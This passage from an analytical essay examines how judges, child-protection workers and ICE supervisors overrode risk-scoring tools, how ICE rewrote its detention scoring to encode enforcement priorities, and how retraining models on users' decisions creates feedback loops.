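Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. To estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released, Angelova and colleagues plotted misconduct rates against release rates across the judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

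The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the tool, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

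The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the tool's factors, so an override log would not identify them. The two groups seem to differ in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

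An agency that adjusted this tool to match all the overrides would mostly learn from judges who predicted misconduct worse than the tool did. Even the good overrides would be hard to copy by changing the points for existing factors, because the judges' advantage came from facts the tool didn't use. The agency would have to record those facts and test whether they predicted misconduct.

These results assume that the judges should try to minimize misconduct among the people they release. The law in this city requires that, and the findings were similar when Angelova and colleagues looked separately at missed hearings, new arrests and different groups of defendants. A judge with a different aim could score badly without being bad at prediction.

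### Users with different aims

Judges in Virginia had another aim. In the early 2000s, the state introduced a risk tool for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. They were also consistently lenient towards young defendants with high scores.

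Courts have long treated young people as less culpable, which may explain why judges are lenient toward them even though youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending. This leniency would look like a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence were to prevent crime. The tool's introduction raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised it by 15. They suggest that earlier research overestimated judges' prediction errors by overlooking aims such as leniency toward the young. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the tool as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

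The overrides were therefore informative, even though they didn't reveal an error in the predictions. If Virginia had responded by cutting the points for youth, the tool would have predicted reoffending less accurately, and its scores would have hidden a decision to be lenient with young people. The state could instead have left the scores alone and written an exception for young people into the decision table, where everyone could see and debate it.

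Users sometimes disagree with scores for reasons that are harder to defend. In the Virginia courts where the tool appeared to have most influence, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In Kentucky, a 2019 study found that judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. If an agency tuned a tool to match those decisions, its scores could reproduce the racial difference through factors that correlate with race, even if the tool did not use race itself.

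Users also think about who will get the blame. Albright (2025) studied a change Kentucky made in June 2011 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. Judges could already see a defendant's risk level, but the state added a recommendation against money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. For defendants near the top of the moderate range, the recommendation itself increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%.

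Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation bears less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, agreement with a tool is ambiguous too. A judge may follow advice to release someone because it offers protection from blame, without finding the prediction accurate.

Elections can raise or lower the override rate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Decisions at ICE also seem to have become harsher near an election, but ICE's users were disagreeing with their tool, while the judges were agreeing with theirs more often. An agency that tracked only the override rate would have concluded that the judges'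 tool was getting better and ICE's was getting worse.

### Child protection workers who knew more than the score

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. A software fault made some of the early scores wrong, and nobody told the workers at the time which ones.

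De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

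The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The highest scores triggered a "mandatory" label, which meant a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the label and 57% of those that had received it by mistake.

These overrides contain information about errors because they match a corrected score that the workers never saw. A general preference for more or fewer investigations would not produce that pattern. Some of the mismatches arose instead because facts about the adults in a case had changed by the time the scores were recalculated, but De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

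They attribute the workers' success partly to their access to the original records as well as the caller's account. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so it is unclear whether people trained with the tool from the start would do as well. Catching a wrong input is easier than improving on a score whose inputs are correct.

A second study of the same tool examined whether workers reduced racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their original analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* after the county supplied corrected data.

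| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the disparity the tool alone would have caused. But the disparity was almost as small before workers started using the tool, so they may have kept most of their earlier habits. Following the tool alone would also have led to more investigations of both Black and white children. A fairer test would compare the workers with the tool at the same overall investigation rate, as Angelova and colleagues do with judges. The larger number of investigations probably does not explain the whole difference, because the rate for Black children would have been 1.36 times the rate for white children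 under the tool alone, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions.

A smaller gap does not show that the workers chose the right families. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

A randomized trial avoids some of these problems. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to another US child protection agency. Teams of workers could consult a risk score for a random set of families but not for the rest. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, using records the workers could already look up. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could consult, although the teams investigated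 no more families overall.

The teams achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate within each range of scores, not by following the score. They investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low ones, both with and without the tool. With the tool, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm, though the evidence for this is weaker.

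Workers had sensible reasons to depart from the score. It summarized a family's history, but they also knew what the caller had just reported. Nearly a third of the children with the highest score had been the subject of an investigation within the past year, so another visit might have added little. The teams' discussion notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances.

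Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but they had to infer this because the agency could not legally let the tool decide. In the trial, the tool also appeared to reduce unnecessary investigations of Black children with low scores, though this result is uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children.

Tuning the score to these workers' decisions would have been a mistake, even though the decisions were good. Because the workers investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at similar rates, a score that matched their choices would have given almost no weight to family history, the information that seems to have helped them.

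### When an override is worth learning from

An override can reveal an error if the user knows a relevant fact the tool lacks or has recorded wrongly. Kentucky's tool, for example, counted people without a permanent address as high risk. A manager at the Bail Project, a charity that posts bail, told The Intercept that her homeless clients came back to court with the charity's help. A judge who knows a defendant has such help has a good reason to override the tool. If the judge records the reason, the court can check whether other defendants with the same help also return.

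The user and the tool must also have the same goal. Agencies could ask users to mark whether they are correcting a fact, disputing the level of risk or making an exception on policy grounds. Users will sometimes choose the most respectable reason, so the agency should check whether overrides differ by race among people with the same score, or jump after a political event. A pattern like the one that followed the union's endorsement would be a reason to exclude data from those days when revising the tool.

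The agency most needs to see what happens after an override. This is easier when the user is more lenient than the tool, because the agency can check whether a released person appears in court. It can't observe whether a detained person would have appeared, so harsh overrides can accumulate for years without anyone learning whether they were necessary.

Angelova and colleagues could work around this because the judges in their city released 83% of defendants, and some released nearly everyone with a low score. ICE released so few people that extrapolating from them to everyone else would be mostly guesswork. ICE would have had to release more people with drug convictions to learn whether its supervisors were right about that group, ideally by randomly assigning similar cases to stricter and more lenient supervisors.

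## Changing the rule to serve an institution's priorities

In November 2014 President Obama ordered immigration officers to concentrate on certain groups, including people with serious convictions, suspected gang members and recent arrivals. On February 11, 2015, ICE headquarters told its field offices that it had revised the RCA to match the order. The 2014 revision, by contrast, had largely followed what supervisors were already doing.

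### Turning a list of priorities into points

An order like Obama's lists categories of people, which somebody has to translate into a scoring tool's factors, points, cut-offs and decision table. The simplest way is to leave the scores alone and add a line to the decision table for each category. ICE mainly used the alternative, which is to treat belonging to a category as a risk factor, with enough points to push people into the risk level that produces the desired recommendation.

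The number of points a factor needs to rule out a low rating depends on the rest of the rule. Suppose the low band ends at *L* points and a person's other factors can subtract at most *m*. A new factor worth *w* points keeps everyone it applies to out of the low band if *w* − *m* > *L*. Evans and Koulish found that the 2015 rule deducted at most 6 points for community ties, and its low band for flight risk ended at 1 point. Any factor worth 8 points or more therefore ruled out a low rating. ICE gave 14 points to people who had entered the country without authorization after January 1, 2014.

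These were the main changes to the scores:

| | January 2014 rule | February 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entered without authorization after January 1, 2014 | Not counted | 14 |
| Abused a visa or the visa waiver programme | Not counted | 7 |
| Avoided removal after a final order | 2 | Not counted |
| Final removal order with no appeal pending | 5 | Not counted |
| Three or more earlier voluntary returns | 5 | Not counted |
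| Lives with immediate family | −3 | −1 |
| US citizen spouse or child | −3 | −1 |
| Work authorization; a lawyer | −1 each | Not counted |
| Flight risk: low / medium / high | −2 or lower / −1 to 2 / 3 or more | 1 or lower / 2 to 8 / 9 or more |
| Minor traffic offence in the past five years | 2 | 0 |
| Suspected gang membership | 5 | 9 |

ICE also gave 7 public safety points to a new group of "serious misdemeanors", which covered drug distribution and weapons offences. The public safety cut-offs did not change, so suspected gang membership alone was now enough for a high-risk rating.

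After the change to traffic offences, a conviction for driving without a licence no longer raised a person's public safety score. This made the tool assess danger more accurately, because many states refused licences to people who could not prove their immigration status.

ICE changed the decision table as well. For people whom the law did not require it to detain and who had no special vulnerability, the table now read:

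| | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |
| High flight risk | Supervisor decides | Detain without bond | Detain without bond |

The tool no longer recommended bond for anyone. It now recommended detention without bond in five of the nine cells, up from two in 2014, and release in one, down from two.

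ICE gave its staff a guide that listed each enforcement priority next to the recommendation the scoring tool would usually produce for it. Convicted felons and suspected gang members would get detention without bond. Recent entrants would get either detention or a referral to a supervisor. For everyone outside the priorities, the listed recommendation was release, with a note that they "will receive low safety and low flight risk scores". ICE could promise this because it had chosen the points to produce that result.

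### A recent arrival under both rules

Suppose ICE arrests a woman in March 2015. She crossed the border without authorization in October 2014, has no criminal record and has lived with her husband for four months. Her case is in ordinary removal proceedings before an immigration judge, so the law does not require ICE to detain her.

Her public safety score is 0 under both rules. Under the 2014 rule, living with family gives her −3 for flight risk, and having a stable address for less than six months adds nothing. Her flight risk is low, so the tool recommends release. Under the 2015 rule, she gets 14 points for her date of entry and −1 for living with family. Her flight risk score is 13, which is high, so the tool leaves the decision to a supervisor. Having relatives nearby could lower her score by another point, but her risk level would stay the same under either rule.

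The table compares her case with two others that involve no criminal record and similar family circumstances. One is the same woman with an earlier date of entry. The other is a man who entered in 2008, received a final removal order in 2012 and avoided removal.

| | 2014 flight risk | 2014 recommendation | 2015 flight risk | 2015 recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman who entered in October 2014 | −3, low | Release | 13, high | Supervisor decides |
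| Same woman, had she entered in December 2013 | −3, low | Release | −1, low | Release |
| Man who avoided removal after a 2012 order | 2 + 5 − 3 = 4, high | Supervisor decides | 1 − 1 = 0, low | Release |

The 2015 rule rates the man a low flight risk, even though he has already evaded immigration enforcement once, because his removal order predates 2014 and adds only 1 point. It rates the woman a high risk, although she has not evaded enforcement since she arrived. No combination of ties could have led to a recommendation to release her, because even six points of deductions would have left her at 8, a medium risk.

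ICE tied the flight-risk factor for recent arrivals to a calendar date rather than to time spent in the country. A few extra points might be reasonable for someone who has just arrived, because they have less to lose by moving on. But the last version with these rules stayed in use until June 2017, when someone who had entered in January 2014 still received 14 points after more than three years in the United States.

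Evans and Koulish also cite figures showing that most people in removal proceedings attend all their hearings, and that most newly arrived families seeking asylum attend their first one. These figures suggest that a high rating was wrong for most recent arrivals. They don't show whether recent arrivals abscond more often than long-settled residents, and ICE would have needed that comparison to justify any extra points.

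ICE seems to have recognized that its new factors were weak grounds for detention on their own. A supervisor who wanted to detain someone only for abusing a visa needed further approval from the field office director.

### The end of release recommendations

In January 2017, President Trump used an executive order to replace Obama's priorities. About three weeks later John Kelly, his secretary of homeland security, told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever the person's criminal history or level of risk. ICE changed the RCA again on June 5, 2017, so that it could recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor, but not recommend release. Reuters reported the change a year later.

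*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measured the effect of the change using regression discontinuity in time, a method that looks for a sudden jump on the date of a change. Comparing average release rates before and after June would not have isolated this effect, because the new administration was also changing whom ICE arrested.

In its simplest form, the method fits one trend to the days before the change and another to the days after it. If *t* is the number of days since June 5 and *y* is the release rate, then:

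Before the change: *y* = *a* + *b* × *t*

After the change: *y* = *a* + *J* + *c* × *t*

The slopes *b* and *c* account for gradual changes, and *J* is the jump on the day the software changed. Suppose releases had fallen steadily from 12% of decisions in January to 10% at the start of June, then dropped overnight to 5% and stayed there. The average before the change would be 11%, so comparing the averages before and after would show a fall of 6 points, which would include part of the earlier decline in the software's effect. The regression would give a *J* of −5.

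The method assumes that nothing else affecting releases changed abruptly on the same day. A second order that took effect that day would make the estimate unreliable. A gradual change in arrests has little effect on the estimate, because people assessed just before June 5 should resemble those assessed just after it.

Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often and began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers followed its detention recommendations almost as often as before, even though it made many more of them. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone against the tool's recommendation.

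The loss of referrals to a supervisor may have mattered more than the loss of release recommendations. Before the change, officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time, so those recommendations offered limited protection. Officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, so someone whose case moved from "supervisor decides" to "detain" lost most of their chance of release. Hausman could not fully test this because ICE changed the flight risk scores at the same time, and he could not separate the effects with the available data. The data also lack demographic details, so he could not check whether the change affected some nationalities or races more than others.

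ICE officers' deference to the tool is unusual. Bail judges often reject recommendations to detain, and Hausman knows of no other setting in which decision-makers almost never reject them. He suggests that ICE officers may follow the tool because they answer to their superiors, whereas judges are independent. He also cites police research showing that management can change what officers do by changing a procedure. When New York City's police had to document street stops more fully, they made fewer stops and found contraband in a larger share of their searches.

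The 2017 version would have looked excellent by ICE's earlier measure of success because its users rarely overrode it, but by then it could no longer recommend the outcome they had most often rejected.

### Outcomes at each level of risk

In New York City and nearby counties, most of the move towards detention came before 2017. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) analysed 33,413 assessments from ICE's New York field office between 2013 and 2019. Among people ICE was not legally required to detain, the share detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015 and 98% by 2018. ICE set bond for 559 people in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016. It released 26% of people in 2014 and about 1.5% in 2018.

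The February 2015 revision cannot explain all of the first jump, because the mix of people ICE arrested also changed. The number of people in this group fell by about half between 2014 and 2015, probably in part because Obama had ordered officers to stop pursuing many long-settled immigrants without serious convictions.

Looking only at people rated low on both scores removes some of this difference. Koulish and Evans found that ICE detained about 40% of them without bond in 2013, 35% in 2014 and 67% after the February 2015 revision. By 2018 it detained almost all of them.

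The rise to 67% is odd, because the tool still recommended releasing this group until June 2017. But recent entrants could no longer score low, so most of the people left in the group were outside the government's priorities. Those whom ICE arrested anyway may have had something in their files that the scores did not capture. Supervisors may also have become stricter for reasons unrelated to the tool. The later rise to almost 100% is easier to connect with policy, because officers had orders to treat everyone alike and the tool had stopped recommending release.

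In New York, people with a recorded special vulnerability fared little better than others. By 2019, ICE was detaining about 85% of them without bond, although this figure includes people the law required it to detain.

The New York data also show that supervisors began overriding the tool more often before the software changed. Their override rate for people with a low public safety risk rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then fell quickly in June, once the tool had stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers' dissent contributed to the change in the algorithm.

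The timing fits that account, but it fits at least as well with supervisors obeying the new policy before headquarters had put it into the software. Kelly's instructions came out in February, just as overrides began to rise, so the same order may have caused both the overrides and the software change. The pattern also suggests that Hausman's estimate is smaller than the policy's total effect. If supervisors across the country were already refusing more releases during the spring, his method would have treated that decline in releases as part of the earlier trend and counted only the extra drop on June 5.

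National records show a similar result. In *Punishing with Impunity* (2021), Koulish and Evans report that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their level of risk. The algorithm was meant to distinguish people by risk, but it was now helping to justify detaining nearly all of them. Koulish and Evans argue that changes to the algorithm had destroyed its fairness, and they treat this as a separate problem from officers' bias.

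Standard comparisons between groups would miss this failure. If ICE detains everyone, the false positive rate is 100% and the false negative rate is zero in every group, so error rates are equal. The scores could also remain calibrated. Blanket detention treats people with equal risk equally, but only by setting the cut-off at zero, so that risk no longer affects who is detained. The 2015 rule failed differently, by giving a high rating to the recent arrival and a low one to the man who had already avoided removal.

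### Policy presented as risk

ICE could reply that the RCA was never meant to be a neutral measure of risk. It wrote in a 2012 staff guide that the tool "was developed to better support ICE immigration enforcement priorities". Koulish and Evans agree that the first version turned priorities from 2011 into weighted factors. On this view, each later revision did what the tool's designers intended by using the priorities of the government then in office.

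Another argument for changing the tool to match a president's priorities is democratic. Voters elect presidents partly for their immigration policies, and ICE cannot arrest or detain everyone the law allows it to, so someone has to decide who comes first. An elected government has a better claim to make that choice than the tool's engineers or field offices with their own customs. Obama's priorities also protected many people, because the order that made detention more likely for recent arrivals required the tool to recommend release for long-settled immigrants with no serious record.

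This argument justifies setting priorities for deportation, but it does much less to justify detaining people while their cases are pending. A government can decide to deport recent arrivals first and still release those who will come to their hearings. The regulations for discretionary detention require ICE to consider whether each person is dangerous or likely to flee, and the Supreme Court has accepted civil detention on those grounds. Being a priority for deportation is a reason to start a case against someone, but it isn't evidence that they will flee.

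ICE could also have followed the priorities without changing anyone's risk score. For the woman who arrived in October 2014, it had at least two ways to reach the same recommendation:

| | What ICE did | An open alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Flight risk on the supervisor's screen | High | Low |
| Reason for the referral | High flight risk | Policy: entered after January 1, 2014 |
| Recommendation | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |

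The supervisor has the same freedom in both cases but different information. A supervisor who reads "high flight risk" has an apparently factual reason to detain her. With the open alternative, the supervisor would know that the tool had rated her likely to attend her hearings and that headquarters wanted a closer look because of her date of entry. Some supervisors would detain her anyway, but they would have to base the decision on the policy.

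Outsiders would have benefited even more from an honest label. Evans and Koulish report that ICE does not give its assessment to the detained person, their lawyer or the immigration judge who reviews the detention. The government had publicly announced its new enforcement priorities, but not that they would raise people's flight risk scores. Nobody outside ICE knew about the 14 points, so lawyers could not object to them.

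Mixing policy into a score also makes the policy harder to remove. Trump ended Obama's priorities in January 2017, but the RCA kept using scores built around them until at least June. Once a score includes points for reasons other than risk, the agency can no longer use it to test how accurately it predicts risk. If people with high scores turned up to their hearings, the agency couldn't tell whether the risk factors or the policy points had made their scores too high.

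The June 2017 revision was more transparent in one respect, because a supervisor could now see a recommendation to detain beside low ratings for both risks, which made it obvious that the recommendation was based on something other than risk. ICE still made the change without telling the public. Hausman suggests that agencies should be as transparent about policy changes made through software as they are about others. That would require both an accurate label for the people using the tool and a published rule for everyone else.

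If ICE had published its rule of detaining recent arrivals regardless of risk, a court could have considered it in 2015, before ICE had applied it to thousands of people. Publishing these policies would not have made them lawful or wise, and a court might have ruled against this one.

### New Jersey's decision table

New Jersey's courts faced similar pressure in 2017 and put their policy in a decision table. Every defendant in the state had a constitutional right to bail until January 1, 2017, when a voter-approved amendment began to let judges detain people before trial. Court staff advise the judges by calculating a defendant's PSA scores and using the table to turn them into a recommendation.

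By April, police and prosecutors were complaining. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2017) wrote to Glenn Grant, the judge who ran the court administration, asking him to add gun offences and dangerous car chases to the PSA's list of violent crimes, which would have changed the risk assessment itself. It also asked him to make the decision table recommend detention automatically for these charges, and for anyone accused of a new crime while on pretrial release, probation or parole.

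The letter described eight cases. In one, a man had allegedly pointed a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend. He scored 2 out of 6 for risk of missing court and 3 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest, and court staff recommended release with monthly reporting. Prosecutors had not asked a judge to detain him, and the office said low scores and release recommendations made detention hard to obtain in such cases. It gave no figures on how often people facing these charges committed new crimes after release, so its evidence was no stronger than ICE's.

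The process was more open, however. The office sent copies of its letter to the public defender and the American Civil Liberties Union, which were likely to object. The following month, the New Jersey Attorney General's Office announced that it had asked for the changes.

The state's Supreme Court approved a narrower set of changes in May 2017. According to New Jersey Courts' *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes*, 13 weapons offences would lead to a recommendation against release, and eight others to closer monitoring. Defendants with charges pending from two earlier releases would also get a recommendation against release, though the attorney general's office had wanted one such release to be enough. The announcement did not mention car chases or people on probation or parole.

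The court announced changes only to the recommendations, not to the PSA's factors or points. The court administration had proposed the changes after talks with the attorney general's office and the public defender, and after an analysis by the Arnold Foundation, which created the PSA. Grant said the changes were based partly on "a review of empirical data", but the announcement included none of that data.

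The legislature made the next major change with a law, signed on June 30, 2022, that required court staff to recommend against release for certain gun crimes. Grant (2022), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, explained to judges how the courts had applied the law. The courts added two steps to the decision table and published the whole table with the legal reason for each addition. Staff still calculate the PSA scores first. They then check the charges, and if these include a listed gun crime, they recommend against release and cite the new law as the reason.

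Under the 2022 table, the man accused of pointing the handgun would get a recommendation against release, because he was charged with both aggravated assault and illegal gun possession. His scores would still be 2 and 3. A judge could see that the recommendation came from the charges and the statute, and decide how much weight to give it.

Grant also told judges that the law created no presumption of detention and that prosecutors still had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be adequate. The new recommendation could count as enough evidence to overcome the usual presumption of release, but only if the judge found probable cause for the gun charge.

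New Jersey's approach is less fair in one respect, because two people with the same scores can receive opposite recommendations if police charged one of them with a gun offence, and a charge is only an accusation. If gun charges predict danger that the PSA misses, the table corrects a gap in the tool. If they don't, it treats people who pose the same risk differently for policy reasons. Because the courts kept the scores separate, researchers could test whether the charges predict danger by comparing released defendants who had the same scores, with and without gun charges. They would need enough defendants with gun charges whom judges had released despite the recommendation.

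The courts were also cautious about other risk tools. In September 2017 the attorney general told police to start using a questionnaire that predicts repeat domestic violence. Porrino (2017) acknowledged in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive 2016-6 v3.0* that the judiciary believed judges could not consider the questionnaire's scores unless the legislature authorized it.

Publication also makes later changes easy to find. A reader can compare New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) with the 2022 table and see within a few minutes that the courts added home invasion and residential burglary to the offences that lead to a recommendation against release when combined with a gun charge. Evans and Koulish needed more than six years and a federal lawsuit to obtain the records they used for the same kind of comparison of the RCA.

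## Retraining a model on its users' decisions

In 2014, ICE officials adjusted their tool to match its users' decisions by comparing those decisions with the tool's recommendations and rewriting the points by hand. Retraining a statistical model can have the same effect without anyone choosing it, because the model learns from agency records that include what users did after seeing the previous version's scores.

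The loop starts when a user sees the model's score for a person and makes a decision. The agency records that decision, or a later event such as a missed hearing. The next model is trained on these records and produces the scores that users see from then on.

If the agency trains the model on users' decisions, the model learns to imitate those users. Training on later events avoids this, but the agency sees those events only for some people, and its own decisions may have caused the events it does see.

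### Outcomes that the court never sees

A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Y* is 1 if a person would miss a hearing, and *X* stands for the factors the tool records. The court wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), but a model trained on the court's records estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, released), as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains.

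Suppose 100 defendants look identical on the recorded factors. Sixty have a relative who will drive them to court, and 10% of those would miss a hearing. The other 40 have no transport, and half would miss a hearing. The true rate for the whole group is 26%. A careful judge asks about transport and releases only the first 60, of whom six fail to appear. A model retrained on those outcomes gives everyone with these factors a risk of 10%, which is too low for the whole group because the judge released only the defendants with transport. If a less careful judge trusts the new score and releases all 100, 26 will miss their hearings.

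Statisticians often correct for missing outcomes by giving extra weight to the released people who most resemble the detained ones. This method assumes that every kind of defendant has a reasonable chance of release. The 2018 paper argues that this assumption is unrealistic when experts decide whom to release, because they may all detain the same kind of person. ICE released so few people that there would have been little data to reweight.

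Researchers are still working out what can be learned from such records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for a judge who sees information the algorithm lacks. In that case, the data can only narrow some measures of error to a range. Getting a single value requires assuming that everyone had some chance of release and that, among people with the same recorded factors, release was unrelated to what they would have done if released. The second assumption does not hold for the judge who asked about transport.

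### The arithmetic of repeated retraining

Training on decisions avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because the agency sees a decision in every case. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the effect of this training.

Let *s* be the tool's score for one kind of person, *u* the score that users think this person deserves, and *w* the weight that retraining gives to the users' view. Then:

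Next score = (1 − *w*) × *s* + *w* × *u*

Suppose the tool starts at 0.30, users hold a fixed view of 0.42, and *w* is 0.5. The next three scores are 0.36, 0.39 and 0.405. Each update halves the remaining distance, so the scores converge on 0.42. With a smaller weight, they still converge on 0.42, but more slowly.

Other users may have no fixed view of the right score and find the tool a little too lenient whatever score it gives. If they always add 0.04 to the current score, each update raises it by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 until it reaches its maximum.

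| Update | Users hold a fixed view of 0.42 | Users always add 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.420 | 0.50 |

An agency that monitored only disagreement between users and the tool would misread both columns. When users hold a fixed view, the gap shrinks from 0.12 to almost nothing, so the tool appears to be improving. When they apply a constant markup, the gap stays at 0.04, so the tool appears not to be changing.

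Suppose two groups have a true risk of 30% and both start with a score of 0.30. Users agree with that score for group A but think group B deserves 0.42. After three updates, group A is still at 0.30 and group B is at 0.405. If the tool recommends detention from 0.40 upwards, it now recommends detaining group B and releasing group A, although their risks are equal. The gap between the groups cannot exceed 0.12, the size of the users' original disagreement. If users instead add 0.04 to group B's current score each time, the gap grows by 0.02 with each update.

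Factors that correlate with group membership, such as neighbourhood, can produce the same gap, though it will be less clear-cut than in this example.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A court or bank that trains a model on outcomes still has a feedback problem if its decisions affect those outcomes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts default, and the higher payments make default more likely. They call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

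"Performative Prediction" studies models that each produce their own data, where retraining finds the model that best fits the data produced by the last one. It proves that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data do not react too strongly. Let *e* be the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit, *k* a limit on how abruptly the slope of the error measure can change, and *c* the minimum curvature of that measure. Retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *e* × *k* / *c*. If *e* × *k* / *c* is below 1, every starting point leads to the same stable model. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle.

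A stable model need not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics applies to borrowers. Suppose that without any model 60% of one type of borrower would default and 40% of another. The model predicts 50% plus *q* for the first type and 50% minus *q* for the second, and the resulting interest rates move the true default rates apart by a fifth of *q* in each direction. Retraining then sets:

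Next *q* = 0.10 + 0.2 × *q*

*q* rises from 0.10 to 0.12, then to 0.124, and settles at 0.125. The stable model predicts that 62.5% of the riskier borrowers will default, and 62.5% do. It is perfectly calibrated, but the bank's interest rates caused 2.5 percentage points of that default rate. The model with the lowest average error is more extreme, with *q* at about 0.167, because widening the gap between the two types' default rates makes defaults easier to predict. Neither stability nor average error measures how the borrowers are affected.

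Medicine often has the opposite problem, where a prediction leads doctors to prevent the outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) analyses risk scores that already guide treatment. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a complication. Doctors see the high score and treat them, and only 10% have the complication. A model retrained on those records rates such patients at 10%, so doctors stop treating them and the risk returns to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar case in which retraining alternates between two wrong models forever.

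These effects can differ between groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system whose positive decisions raise the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, and whose negative decisions lower it by the same amount. The first model is unbiased. After about 10,000 time steps of retraining, its predictions settle about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other, compared with what people were like before the system influenced them. Comparing the predictions with recorded outcomes would not reveal the problem, because the decisions have changed the outcomes too.

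Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. This is a reasonable simplification for studying applicants who react to a lender's rules. It fits the users of a scoring tool less well, since ICE supervisors became harsher near an election while using the same version of their tool.

### What strong feedback settles on

The 2020 theory guarantees convergence only when the model's influence is limited. More recently, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied models that largely determine their own training data. He divides what the next model learns into two parts:

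Next model = *a* × stable signal + *b* × current model

The stable signal is the part of the data that does not depend on the model, such as video quality on a video recommendation site. The number *b* measures how much the model influences its own training data. Retraining converges if *b* is between −1 and 1, and there is no stable point if *b* is exactly 1.

Both columns of the earlier table fit this formula. When users have a fixed view, *b* = 1 − *w* = 0.5, so the scores converge. When users always add 0.04, *b* = 1, so the scores keep rising.

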